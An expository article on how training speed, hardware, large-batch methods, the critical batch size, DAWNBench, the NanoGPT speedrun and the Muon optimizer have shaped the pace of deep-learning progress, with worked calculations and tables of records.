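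In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. They retrained well-known image networks and counted the arithmetic operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. That number fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. They calculated that hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

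On AlexNet's two GPUs, a 44-fold saving would cut training time from five or six days to about three hours, if the newer networks used the chips equally well. The elevenfold hardware gain would then cut it to about 16 minutes. Most researchers instead used the savings to train larger and more accurate networks, and typical runs stayed long, much as Sutskever would later describe.

Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalization and residual connections with part of the gain, along with sparsity (leaving out many of the connections between units), automated searches for better designs and better choices of network size. GoogLeNet, which came out before batch normalization, had already achieved a 4.3-fold saving, which leaves about a tenfold saving for everything that came later, including these two discoveries. The total is also uncertain, since it would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's creators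 had stopped training when its accuracy had almost levelled off. ResNet was built to reach higher accuracy than any earlier network, which a measure of efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy doesn't capture.

### Did faster experiments cause the discoveries?

GPUs let small teams do work that had recently needed a very large computer. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that another team solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Three people made AlexNet on two GPUs designed for video games, and two researchers, He and Sun, could train a competitive network on one GPU in three to four days. Teams like these could try a new variant every few days without having to ask for a cluster.

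Batch normalization and residual connections both had precedents. Researchers had known since at least 1998 that a network learns faster if its inputs have means of zero and similar spreads, and batch normalization makes much the same adjustment between layers. In 2013, Caglar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio put a similar standardization layer inside a network for a different purpose. Shortcuts that skip layers appear in textbooks from the 1990s. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, uses learned gates to carry information across many steps of a sequence.

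In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Schmidhuber and two colleagues used such gates to build highway networks. Each layer of a highway network calculates

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

where H(x) is the layer's normal output and the gate T(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. With the gate at 0, the input passes through unchanged. A residual connection removes the gate and always adds the input. He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work and noted that nobody had shown them becoming more accurate at depths of over 100 layers. When two teams find nearly the same solution in the same year, it is likely that something they shared had made the solution easier to find. They could have shared fast GPUs, but they also shared a well-known problem and the same earlier literature.

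A rough calculation helps to separate these possibilities, because it shows how early someone could have run the basic tests. In their smallest experiment, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a network with about 100,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, using 50,000 updates of 60 images each. Training takes about six operations per weight for each image, so the total is

100,000 × 6 × 60 × 50,000 = 1.8 × 10¹² operations

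A 1998 desktop computer performing 100 million operations a second would have finished this test in five hours. The set of digit images also dates from the 1990s, so a researcher could have run the test overnight on the same data about 17 years before batch normalization appeared.

The 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 was a much larger experiment. Its design implies about 750 million operations per training image, and He and colleagues trained it for 64,000 updates of 128 images each, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations in total. This would have taken nearly two years on the 1998 desktop and less than two hours on a 2015 GPU running at a trillion operations a second.

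Faster hardware probably mattered a great deal for residual connections, although the highway network team had seen similar trouble in deep networks on the digit images, where tests take less compute. The wait for a first test was not what held back batch normalization. Few people in the 1990s were trying to train networks deep enough to need it, and its largest benefits appeared on networks such as Inception. Hardware may still have caused the delay indirectly, because without fast chips nobody had a 20-layer network to improve.

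Data and software also changed during these years. ImageNet was a hard enough problem that deeper networks did better on it, and its competition showed whose methods worked best. Caffe, a free software package for training image networks, appeared in 2013. Simonyan and Zisserman built their system on it, and Kaiming He and colleagues noted that anyone could add residual connections in Caffe without changing the code that does the training. Better software is only partly an alternative to faster turnaround as an explanation for progress, because turnaround time includes coding. A package that saves two weeks of programming shortens it just as a faster chip does.

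#### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs handled the large matrix multiplications badly. The field accepted deep networks only decades later, after researchers had repurposed graphics chips for these calculations.

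Batch normalization and residual connections fit this account well. Batch normalization computes averages over a batch that the GPU is already processing, and a residual connection is an addition. The transformer fits even better, because its inventors chose the design partly for how much work it can do in parallel. The older recurrent network processes a sentence of n words in n sequential steps, while the transformer's attention layers process all the words at once. Hooker's example of a design that fared badly is the capsule network, an alternative design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs.

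An idea that runs slowly also takes longer to test, so Hooker's account overlaps with the one based on turnaround time. But if turnaround time is what matters, faster chips should lead to more discoveries in general, whereas if Hooker is right, they should lead mainly to more discoveries of ideas that suit those chips, and researchers may mistake other ideas for failures. She concedes that her claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

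#### Howard's case against large computers

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that important results don't need large computers. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) lists batch normalization, ReLU, dropout, the LSTM and Adam (a popular rule for updating weights) as ideas that people created without large computing infrastructure. Howard's group had just trained an ImageNet network for about $40 on rented machines.

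If Howard is right, total compute cannot explain these discoveries, because a laboratory with a hundred times more compute would have had no great advantage in making them. Short turnaround still might. An experiment that needs few operations, such as the handwritten-digit test of batch normalization, can finish quickly even on one machine, and the researcher can run the next one the same day.

Howard's list does not prove that short turnaround was the cause. The LSTM came out in 1997, when even small experiments were slow by later standards. Batch normalization is also a weaker example than he suggests, because Ioffe and Szegedy ran their ImageNet tests on Google's large distributed system. People could have had the idea without such a system, but these were the tests that showed its usefulness. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), Howard himself argued that skilled experimenters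 should always be able to catch up with and pass unskilled ones who have faster machines. On that view, research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and reading their results, matters more than turnaround time. He was also making a case for his own group's mission of opening deep learning to people without large budgets.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Published papers mostly describe what worked. To find out why it worked when it did, historians would need research teams' logs, including records of the variants that failed. A useful log would give the date of each idea, when its run started and ended, how many chips the run used, the result, and which experiment the team tried next because of that result. The competing explanations predict different patterns in these logs.

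| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| Short turnaround | A chain of failed variants, each suggested by the one before; more discoveries per chip-hour in teams with shorter waits |
| Total compute | Discoveries rise with chip-hours, even in teams whose individual runs stay slow |
| Hardware lottery | Teams drop promising ideas because they run badly on GPUs |
| Older ideas and a shared problem | Few trials before success; several teams reach the same solution at about the same time, whatever their waits |

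Ioffe and Szegedy mention an early version of batch normalization that failed. It calculated the mean separately from the weight updates, and they report that the network "blows up" under this approach. If an update adds a constant to every value in the batch to reduce the error, normalization then subtracts a mean that has grown by the same constant, so neither the output nor the error changes. The next update adds the constant again, and the total added grows without limit. In the version that worked, the updates take the normalization into account.

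They learned from this failure what to try next, as the turnaround explanation requires, but they didn't report when it happened or how long the run took. If the run failed within ten minutes, they could have tested a repair the same afternoon, and short turnaround would be part of the reason for their progress. If they could have worked out the algebra on paper first, the length of the run hardly mattered.

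Logs from a single team would not settle whether shorter waits lead to more discoveries, because good teams may get both better computers and better ideas. A stronger test would use changes in waiting time unrelated to the researchers' quality, such as a late delivery of GPUs or a cluster failure that doubled the queue for a month. If discoveries became rarer after such delays, even among teams that used as many chip-hours as before, the longer wait would be the likely cause.

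## Training on ImageNet in one hour, then in 18 minutes

Researchers can't easily test whether shorter waits for results cause discoveries, but several teams have publicly shown how much they can shorten those waits. In 2017 Facebook cut the training time of one image network from 29 hours to one hour. Over the next year, entrants in a Stanford contest cut the time for a similar task from ten days to 18 minutes.

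Facebook's team, which included Kaiming He, trained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) explained in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* that they did the work because long training times "impede research and development progress". Sutskever had cited their 256-GPU result to Musk.

### How 256 GPUs share one run

The team used data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a complete copy of the network. Each update has four steps:

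1. The software divides the batch among the GPUs.
2. Each GPU calculates a gradient from its own examples, meaning the direction and amount by which each weight should change.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every GPU applies the same average to its own copy, so the copies stay identical.

Facebook gave each GPU 32 images per update, so eight GPUs processed batches of 256 images and 256 GPUs processed batches of 8,192. Both runs went through the 1.28 million training images 90 times, which took about 450,000 updates with the small batch and 14,000 with the large one. Each update took roughly a quarter of a second in both runs, so nearly all the time saved came from making fewer updates.

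With 32 times as many GPUs, training was about 29 times faster, a scaling efficiency of about 90 percent. Total compute rose only from 232 GPU-hours to about 256, so a laboratory that already owned the GPUs could get its result a day earlier by using 10 percent more compute.

The difficulty was accuracy. If a run makes 32 times fewer updates, each has to move the weights further. Let w be the weights, η the learning rate and g₁ to gₖ the gradients from k small batches. After k small updates the weights are

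w − η(g₁ + … + gₖ)

One update on all k batches together, with learning rate η′, gives

w − η′(g₁ + … + gₖ)/k

One large-batch update matches k small-batch updates if η′ = kη, where η is the small-batch learning rate and η′ is the large-batch rate. Facebook made the batch 32 times larger, so it also multiplied the learning rate by 32. This linear rule assumes that the gradients hardly change during the k small updates. Early in training they change fast and the rule fails, so the team began with the small-batch learning rate and raised it a little at every update during the first five passes through the data. This procedure is known as warm-up.

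| Batch size | Learning rate | Photographs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 for five passes, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | Gradual rise from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

The first and last rows differ by about as much as runs vary by chance. The error began to climb above 8,192 images, and training broke down above about 65,000.

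Goyal and colleagues also found a way to save time without extra chips. If a large-batch setting was going to succeed, its error on the training images matched that of the small-batch run after about 20 of the 90 passes; otherwise, a gap remained throughout. A researcher comparing large-batch settings could therefore stop after less than a quarter of the run. This shortcut works for changes of batch size, where the training error curves should coincide, but a new network design might start slowly and finish ahead.

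### Where the contest's 800-fold speed-up came from

Stanford's DAWN research project opened its DAWNBench contest in late 2017. Entrants had to train a network until the correct label was among its five best guesses for 93 percent of test photographs. They could choose the network, hardware and software. The table lists one series of entries, drawn from Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*, the fast.ai posts and the winning team's slides, *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*.

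| Date | Network and hardware | Time | Cost | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | ResNet-152, 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,112.64 | – |
| December 2017 | ResNet-152, 8 P100 GPUs | 44 hours 28 minutes | Not given | 5.5 |
| January 2018 | ResNet-50, 8 V100 GPUs | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358.22 | 3.0 |
| April 2018 | fast.ai, 8 V100 GPUs | 2 hours 57 minutes | About $25 | 5.0 |
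| August 2018 | fast.ai and partners, 128 V100 GPUs | 18 minutes | About $40 (some accounts give $35) | 9.8 |

The speed-ups in the last column multiply to about 810-fold. Newer GPUs account for much of the first two gains, but the December entry also used different software, and the January entry used a network that needs about a third as much calculation per image.

The April entry ran on the same type of machine as January's. Part of the gain came from lower precision. The January entry stored numbers in 32 bits, while fast.ai mostly used 16, which the V100 has special circuits to process quickly. The rest came from better methods, such as training on small versions of the photographs before larger ones, and a better learning rate schedule.

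These figures don't show how much of the speedup came from lower precision and how much from better methods, but Google's entries provide some evidence. Google's training chip, the TPU, used a 16-bit format from the beginning. On a single TPU, training took 12 hours 27 minutes and cost $82.07 in March 2018. By September it took 2 hours 45 minutes and cost $12.60, according to Stanford DAWN. Training became 4.5 times faster without a new chip or a change of number format. Roughly the last factor of two came after Google's engineers adopted fast.ai's techniques.

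In August, fast.ai used 16 times as many GPUs as in April and finished training 9.8 times faster, an efficiency of 61 percent. Training time fell from three hours to 18 minutes, while the cost rose by about 60 percent. The extra GPUs probably account for only part of the speedup, because the group also improved its image cropping in those months.

The gains also depended on one another. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* examines the parts of the best entry for the smaller CIFAR-10 image set. That entry needed chips with 16-bit circuits, software that could use them, and large batches with warm-up, so a laboratory that bought only the chips would have missed much of the benefit.

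Contest entries can be fragile, because entrants need only one good run. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, reran the leading entries five times each. Fast.ai's entry reached the target accuracy in four of five runs on one machine, three of five on four machines and all five on sixteen. The contest's organisers also collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The correct label was among the top five predictions of the network trained on sixteen machines for 91.3 percent of them, compared with 92.2 percent for a standard ResNet-50. A researcher comparing two designs could probably accept that loss, but an occasional failed run is a bigger nuisance because she has to find out whether the design or the training caused it.

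### The critical batch size

Facebook's error rate rose when batches exceeded 8,192 images, for a reason that applies to all data-parallel training. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction to move the weights, and averaging over more examples makes that estimate less noisy. When the estimate is mostly noise, doubling the batch makes an update nearly twice as useful. Once the estimate is close to the true direction, doubling adds little because another batch of the same size would give almost the same direction.

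McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed the trade-off as

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

where

- S is the number of updates a run makes to reach a chosen level of performance;
- Smin is the smallest number of updates that could reach it, which would take enormous batches;
- E is the number of training examples the run processes on the way, counting repeats;
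- Emin is the smallest number of examples that could reach it, which would take very small batches.

The critical batch size is Bcrit = Emin/Smin. A run with batch size B processes E = B × S examples, and solving for S and E gives

S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin(1 + B/Bcrit)

If every update takes the same time, S determines how long the run lasts and E determines how much compute it uses. The table applies the formulas to a run that takes ten days on 1,000 chips at the critical batch size, with the number of chips proportional to the batch size.

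| Batch size | Updates | Examples | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Bcrit | 11 × Smin | 1.1 × Emin | 100 | 55 | 5,500 |
| Bcrit | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 × Bcrit | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin | 10,000 | 5.5 | 55,000 |
| 100 × Bcrit | 1.01 × Smin | 101 × Emin | 100,000 | 5.05 | 505,000 |

Below the critical size, adding chips shortens the run for relatively little extra compute. Going from 100 chips to 1,000 saves 45 days and less than doubles the compute. The next tenfold increase saves four and a half days and multiplies the compute by 5.5. Adding 90,000 more chips after that saves about eleven hours, and no number of chips can bring the run below five days.

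McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula from simplifying assumptions, then checked it by training networks at many batch sizes. The formula fitted most tasks well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers to probably more than 10 million observations for the full game of Dota 2. It also grew during training, typically tenfold or more, because a network first learns patterns found in almost every example and then learns rarer ones.

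McCandlish and colleagues estimated that the limit for ImageNet was a batch of about 15,000 images. By their formula, Facebook's batch of 8,192 should have needed about 50% more examples than its batch of 256, yet Facebook reached the same accuracy with the same number. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried the latest techniques and that other teams had used batches of 64,000 efficiently. The limit therefore depends partly on the training method, and researchers can change it.

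In *How AI training scales* (2018), a post about these results, OpenAI linked them to the pace of the whole field. It expected harder tasks and better models to tolerate larger batches, and wrote that faster training "accelerates research through faster iteration times".

### Measurements on language models

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers measure batch size in tokens. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on the size of the model.

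Smin, the minimum number of sequential updates, equals the minimum number of tokens divided by the critical batch size, so it also grows as the square root of the amount of text. If a laboratory trains on 100 times more text, it can use batches ten times larger, but it still has to make ten times as many updates in sequence. Adding chips can offset only part of the growth, so the minimum training time rises unless each update becomes faster.

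In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit at different points in the training of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. At each point, they continued training from a saved copy of the model with several batch sizes and found the largest batch that did no worse than smaller ones after another 2 billion tokens. For both models, the limit was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, the team trained the 1B model with 43 percent fewer updates and got a slightly better result.

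Two parts of the 2018 work have held up less well. OpenAI proposed using the noise in the gradients to estimate the critical batch size with little compute, but Merrill and colleagues found that this estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The formula also implies that a batch of one example makes the best use of data. In practice, very small batches do worse with AdamW, the usual rule for updating a language model's weights, and the best batch size grows with the amount of data, as Schaipp (2026) shows in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*. The formula is most useful for estimating how much a large batch can still speed up training.

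A better update rule can raise the limit on useful batch size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found that increasing the batch size beyond 25 million tokens gave worse models with AdamW, but two newer rules, Muon and SOAP, worked well with up to 100 million. In one test, they trained a model on 3 trillion tokens, which takes 120,000 updates with batches of 25 million. With Muon and batches three times as large, training took little more than 40,000 updates, and the model did about as well on standard tests as one trained with AdamW at the original batch size. Muon therefore allowed a laboratory to shorten training by using three times as many chips, which would have saved almost no time with AdamW.

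Larger batches can often speed up small experiments. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens gave almost the same result on a run of 10.4 billion tokens. The largest batch needed about 5,000 updates instead of 40,000, so a team with enough chips could have finished up to eight times faster with little loss of quality. The team would still have needed to find a suitable learning rate for the larger batch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that knowing the critical batch size is not enough to choose one.

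Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers and learns from their scores, adds another wait. The model produces each answer one token at a time, and no update can begin until enough answers are ready. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the time to generate a batch of B answers as d₀ + d₁B, where d₀ is a delay that does not depend on batch size. Larger batches spread this fixed delay over more answers.

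### Delays between chips

The calculation above assumed that an update takes the same time on 100,000 chips as on 100. In practice, an update usually takes longer on more chips because they have to exchange gradients.

ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its gradients take up about 100 megabytes. One of Facebook's GPUs needed about 0.12 seconds to calculate them. Goyal and colleagues sent the gradients for one layer while the GPUs were still calculating those for the next, so most of the exchange added no time. They estimated that this needed about 15 gigabits per second, and their network could carry 50.

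Communication time depends on the delay in each round of messages as well as on network capacity. Facebook's 256 GPUs sat in 32 servers. Passing partial sums around a ring of p servers takes 2(p − 1) rounds, or 62 for 32 servers. Exchanging them in pairs, and doubling the distance between partners each time, takes 2 log₂ p rounds, or 10. Goyal and colleagues found the pairwise scheme about three times faster on 32 servers.

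Coleman and colleagues found that contest entries using many machines often spent more than half of their time on communication. In May 2019, Huawei trained a ResNet-50 to the contest's target in 2 minutes 43 seconds, using 128 V100 GPUs connected by a fast network. The 18-minute run had used the same number and type of GPUs, so none of the 6.6-fold gain came from adding more. The record does not show how much came from the network and how much from software.

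The usual remedy for communication delay is a larger batch, because the chips then exchange gradients less often. Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* recommends this for what some researchers call the "latency wall". But the critical batch size limits how large a batch is useful. If each of the 120,000 updates in NVIDIA's run took at least one second, the run would take at least 33 hours, however many chips the company added. At ten seconds per update, it would take about two weeks.

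### Were researchers held back by training time at all?

In late 2018 a contributor to an AI forum used a contest in fast training to argue that waiting for results was not the main obstacle to progress. Nearly all the winning techniques were public knowledge before the contest began, but most researchers had not adopted them, and they were not on by default in the standard software. The contributor reasoned that people would surely have made the effort to adopt them if waiting had been the main obstacle.

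The contributor drew the same conclusion from grid searches, arguing that people who waste so much computation on them cannot be very short of it. In a grid search, a researcher trains a network with every combination of several settings, so five values for each of three settings require 125 runs. Published methods could find good settings with far fewer runs, but hardly anyone seemed to use them.

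One of several objections from other participants was that ImageNet was by then a small, nearly solved problem. Training on it took about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, and wasting compute matters little on a problem that size. Researchers seemed more careful on the hardest problems, and DeepMind had just reported using an efficient search method to choose AlphaGo's settings.

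Another participant pointed out that the fivefold gain on V100 machines included the change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The contributor had overlooked this and conceded that the gain was less impressive, but cited the TPU entries. The critic suspected that much of the TPU gain came from adapting old code to a new chip. Even so, the last factor of two came from techniques that anyone could have used.

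The best-funded teams may also have behaved differently from the average researcher. In its slides, the winning team lists as a motivation that "training was fast in Google" already. If so, the people most likely to make major advances had solved the problem of slow training privately, and everyone else's habits are weak evidence of what limited progress. Google's contest entries are some evidence against this, because its engineers needed months, and ideas from a small outside group, to get the best performance from their own chip.

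The popularity of grid searches suggests that compute was plentiful, not that waiting was harmless. All 125 runs can go at the same time, so with enough chips the researcher has her answer in the time one run takes. A search that chooses each setting based on earlier results might need only 20 runs, but if each takes a day, she waits 20 days. Someone who cares about turnaround and has chips to spare would therefore choose the grid.

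The unused speed-ups have a similar explanation, because turnaround time includes the time spent on engineering. Howard's group decided to enter the contest ten days before the deadline. Its fivefold speed-up saved under 12 hours per run compared with the January entry, so if preparing its own entry took all ten days, the group would have needed 21 consecutive runs to make up the time. A researcher who planned five runs would have finished sooner by ignoring the known techniques. The calculation changes if somebody else has already written the code, or if an AI agent can write it. If an agent did the same work in a day, the speed-up would save time overall from the third run onwards.

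## The NanoGPT speedrun and the Muon optimizer

In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to predict text to a set standard in the least time. Every run uses eight H100 GPUs, so a faster run has to come from better methods or better code, whereas entrants in Stanford's DAWNBench contest could finish sooner by renting more GPUs. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Early in the contest, Jordan and others developed the Muon optimizer, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used to train a model with a trillion weights.

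### The rules and the records

Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, set the target as an average loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then

loss = average of −ln p

A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a probability of about 0.038 for the correct next token, equivalent to choosing each token from about 27 equally likely candidates.

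The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. His run took 90 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and cost $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The same run takes 45 minutes on eight H100s.

Entrants may change almost anything except the text. They must repeat a run enough times to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that its average loss meets the target. Jordan also banned some compiler settings that saved about three seconds per run but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Even without those settings, starting the code for the first time took about five minutes in early 2025, when the record was three minutes, so the turnaround time was much longer than the timed run. But short runs make repeats practical, and many later records needed them because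 they improved the time by less than 1 percent, too little to distinguish from chance in a single run.

The table combines Jordan's list with later figures from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's version |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, new encoding of word positions |
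| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the network |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, software for faster attention over long texts |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Merged calculations, a mix of long and short attention |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 57 more records, mostly worth under 3 percent each |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 8-bit arithmetic, a large table of word sequences and other changes |
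| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table |

In the seven weeks after Muon's first record, contestants set ten more and cut the record time from 24.9 minutes to 4.66. One machine can complete more than 50 runs of 25 minutes in a day, so contestants could test many changes, one after another, between records.

Most of the progress came from ideas that already existed. METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions only 1.6. Short runs let contestants find out quickly which published methods worked together, but did not produce many new ones.

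The 6.7-second record uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. Brunborg has them process 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of the tokens that usually follow each short sequence. The language model receives the most likely ones as hints and learns how much to rely on them. On some passages that occur only one to five times in that text, including lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases. A large model trained on trillions of tokens can already predict many of those phrases, so the sixfold gain at 124 million weights is probably a poor guide to the gain at 100 billion.

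### How Muon changes the weights

AdamW and Muon are optimizers, another name for update rules. AdamW adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. Muon works on a layer's whole matrix, the rectangular grid that its weights form. Each update has three steps:

1. Add the new gradient Gₜ to a fading total of earlier ones: Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ, where μ is typically 0.95.
2. Replace Mₜ with a matrix Oₜ that has the same directions but nearly equal strengths in all of them.
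3. Change the weights: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ, where η is the learning rate.

The second step relies on the fact that any matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold a set of independent directions and Σ holds a strength for each. In practice a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update moves the weights a long way in those and hardly at all in the others. Muon sets every strength to roughly 1, which gives O ≈ UVᵀ. The likely benefit is that the network also learns from the weak directions, which may matter for rarer patterns in the data.

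Calculating U, Σ and V exactly at every update would have made Muon too slow to be useful, according to Jordan. Muon instead divides M by its overall size, calls the result X, and repeats one formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The directions stay the same, and each strength s becomes 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table shows what happens to two directions, one of which starts 100 times stronger than the other.

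| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The strengths never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found by experiment that this hardly matters, so he could choose the coefficients that raise weak directions fastest. The formula uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well, and adds less than 2 percent to the running time.

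Jordan made several of these choices in an even smaller contest, where entrants train an image network on CIFAR-10 in a few seconds on one GPU. He used these short runs to test the order of the first two steps, the form of the polynomial, its coefficients and the use of 16-bit numbers, and so made the method fast enough to use. The main idea came from theory. Jeremy Bernstein had sent him a draft paper, written with Laker Newhouse, that suggested this family of formulas as a way to calculate Shampoo, an older optimizer.

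In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon's first record was 1.26 times faster than the previous one. Later versions of the project's documentation put the gain between 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold. For instance, the repository *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of more than 30 percent in sample efficiency, the amount learned from each token.

### The fixes that larger models needed

Moonshot AI tested Muon on larger models in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). In a long run, an 800-million-weight model at first learned faster with the original Muon than with AdamW, but some weights kept growing and the advantage faded. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and was already standard with AdamW.

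The other fix concerned the shape of the matrices. If O has A rows and B columns and all its strengths are 1, the squares of its entries add up to the smaller of A and B. The typical size of one entry is therefore

1 / √max(A, B)

In a square matrix with 1,024 rows, each weight moves by about 0.031 times the learning rate. With 16,384 rows, it moves by only 0.008 times the learning rate. Moonshot multiplied O by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical entry 0.2 whatever the shape, about the same as with AdamW. The full update became

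Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2√max(A, B) · Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. A contest in which everyone trains a model of the same size gives little reason to look for this problem.

With both changes, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Moonshot met another problem while developing Kimi K2, the trillion-weight model it released in July 2025. Attention compares a query from one token with a key from another and gives each pair a score. In a test with a 53-billion-weight model, the largest scores soon passed 1,000, a level at which training can become unstable. The K2 report describes a remedy called QK-Clip. If the largest score S in one part of the attention layer exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that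 produce the keys by √(100/S). When S is 400, both sets of weights shrink by half, and the score falls to 100. With QK-Clip, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

This problem probably didn't show up in the speedrun because contestants added QK-norm ten days after Muon's first record. QK-norm keeps queries and keys at a fixed scale, which limits the scores. It was incompatible with K2's type of attention, so Moonshot had to find another way to limit them.

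K2 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, so its training took about 400,000 times as much compute as Karpathy's 45-minute run. Jordan could test a change to Muon within minutes, but finding out whether Muon worked in a trillion-weight model, and what it needed there, took the nine months between Muon's first speedrun record and K2's release.

METR notes that the Chinese model GLM-4.5 also uses Muon. Jordan and colleagues credit Essential AI with showing that Muon works especially well with large batches, which can shorten the wait for large runs too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Stanford researchers tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care and found that the gain over AdamW from optimizers of Muon's type fell from 1.4-fold at 100 million weights to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's twofold saving may be partly due to how it tuned its comparison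 runs, or to differences in the training set-up. Muon clearly works at large scale, but a laboratory that tested it only on a small model could have overestimated its benefit at larger scale.

### How often small results carry over

Other speedrun techniques have also worked on a moderately larger model. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. His run cost $233, while Karpathy's cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the same version was about 3.5 times faster than the baseline. The tests differ, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable, but most of the gain seems to have carried over to a model 12 times larger.

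Karpathy later put many of the contest's improvements into nanochat, his own small training project. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he said that nanochat beat the original GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI had needed seven days and about $43,000 in 2019. Much of the saving comes from newer chips and from methods that originated elsewhere.

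For anything larger, researchers have mostly looked at past innovations. They often express an improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which compute would have to increase to produce the same gain. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for the research group Epoch AI, divides improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only with a lot of compute.

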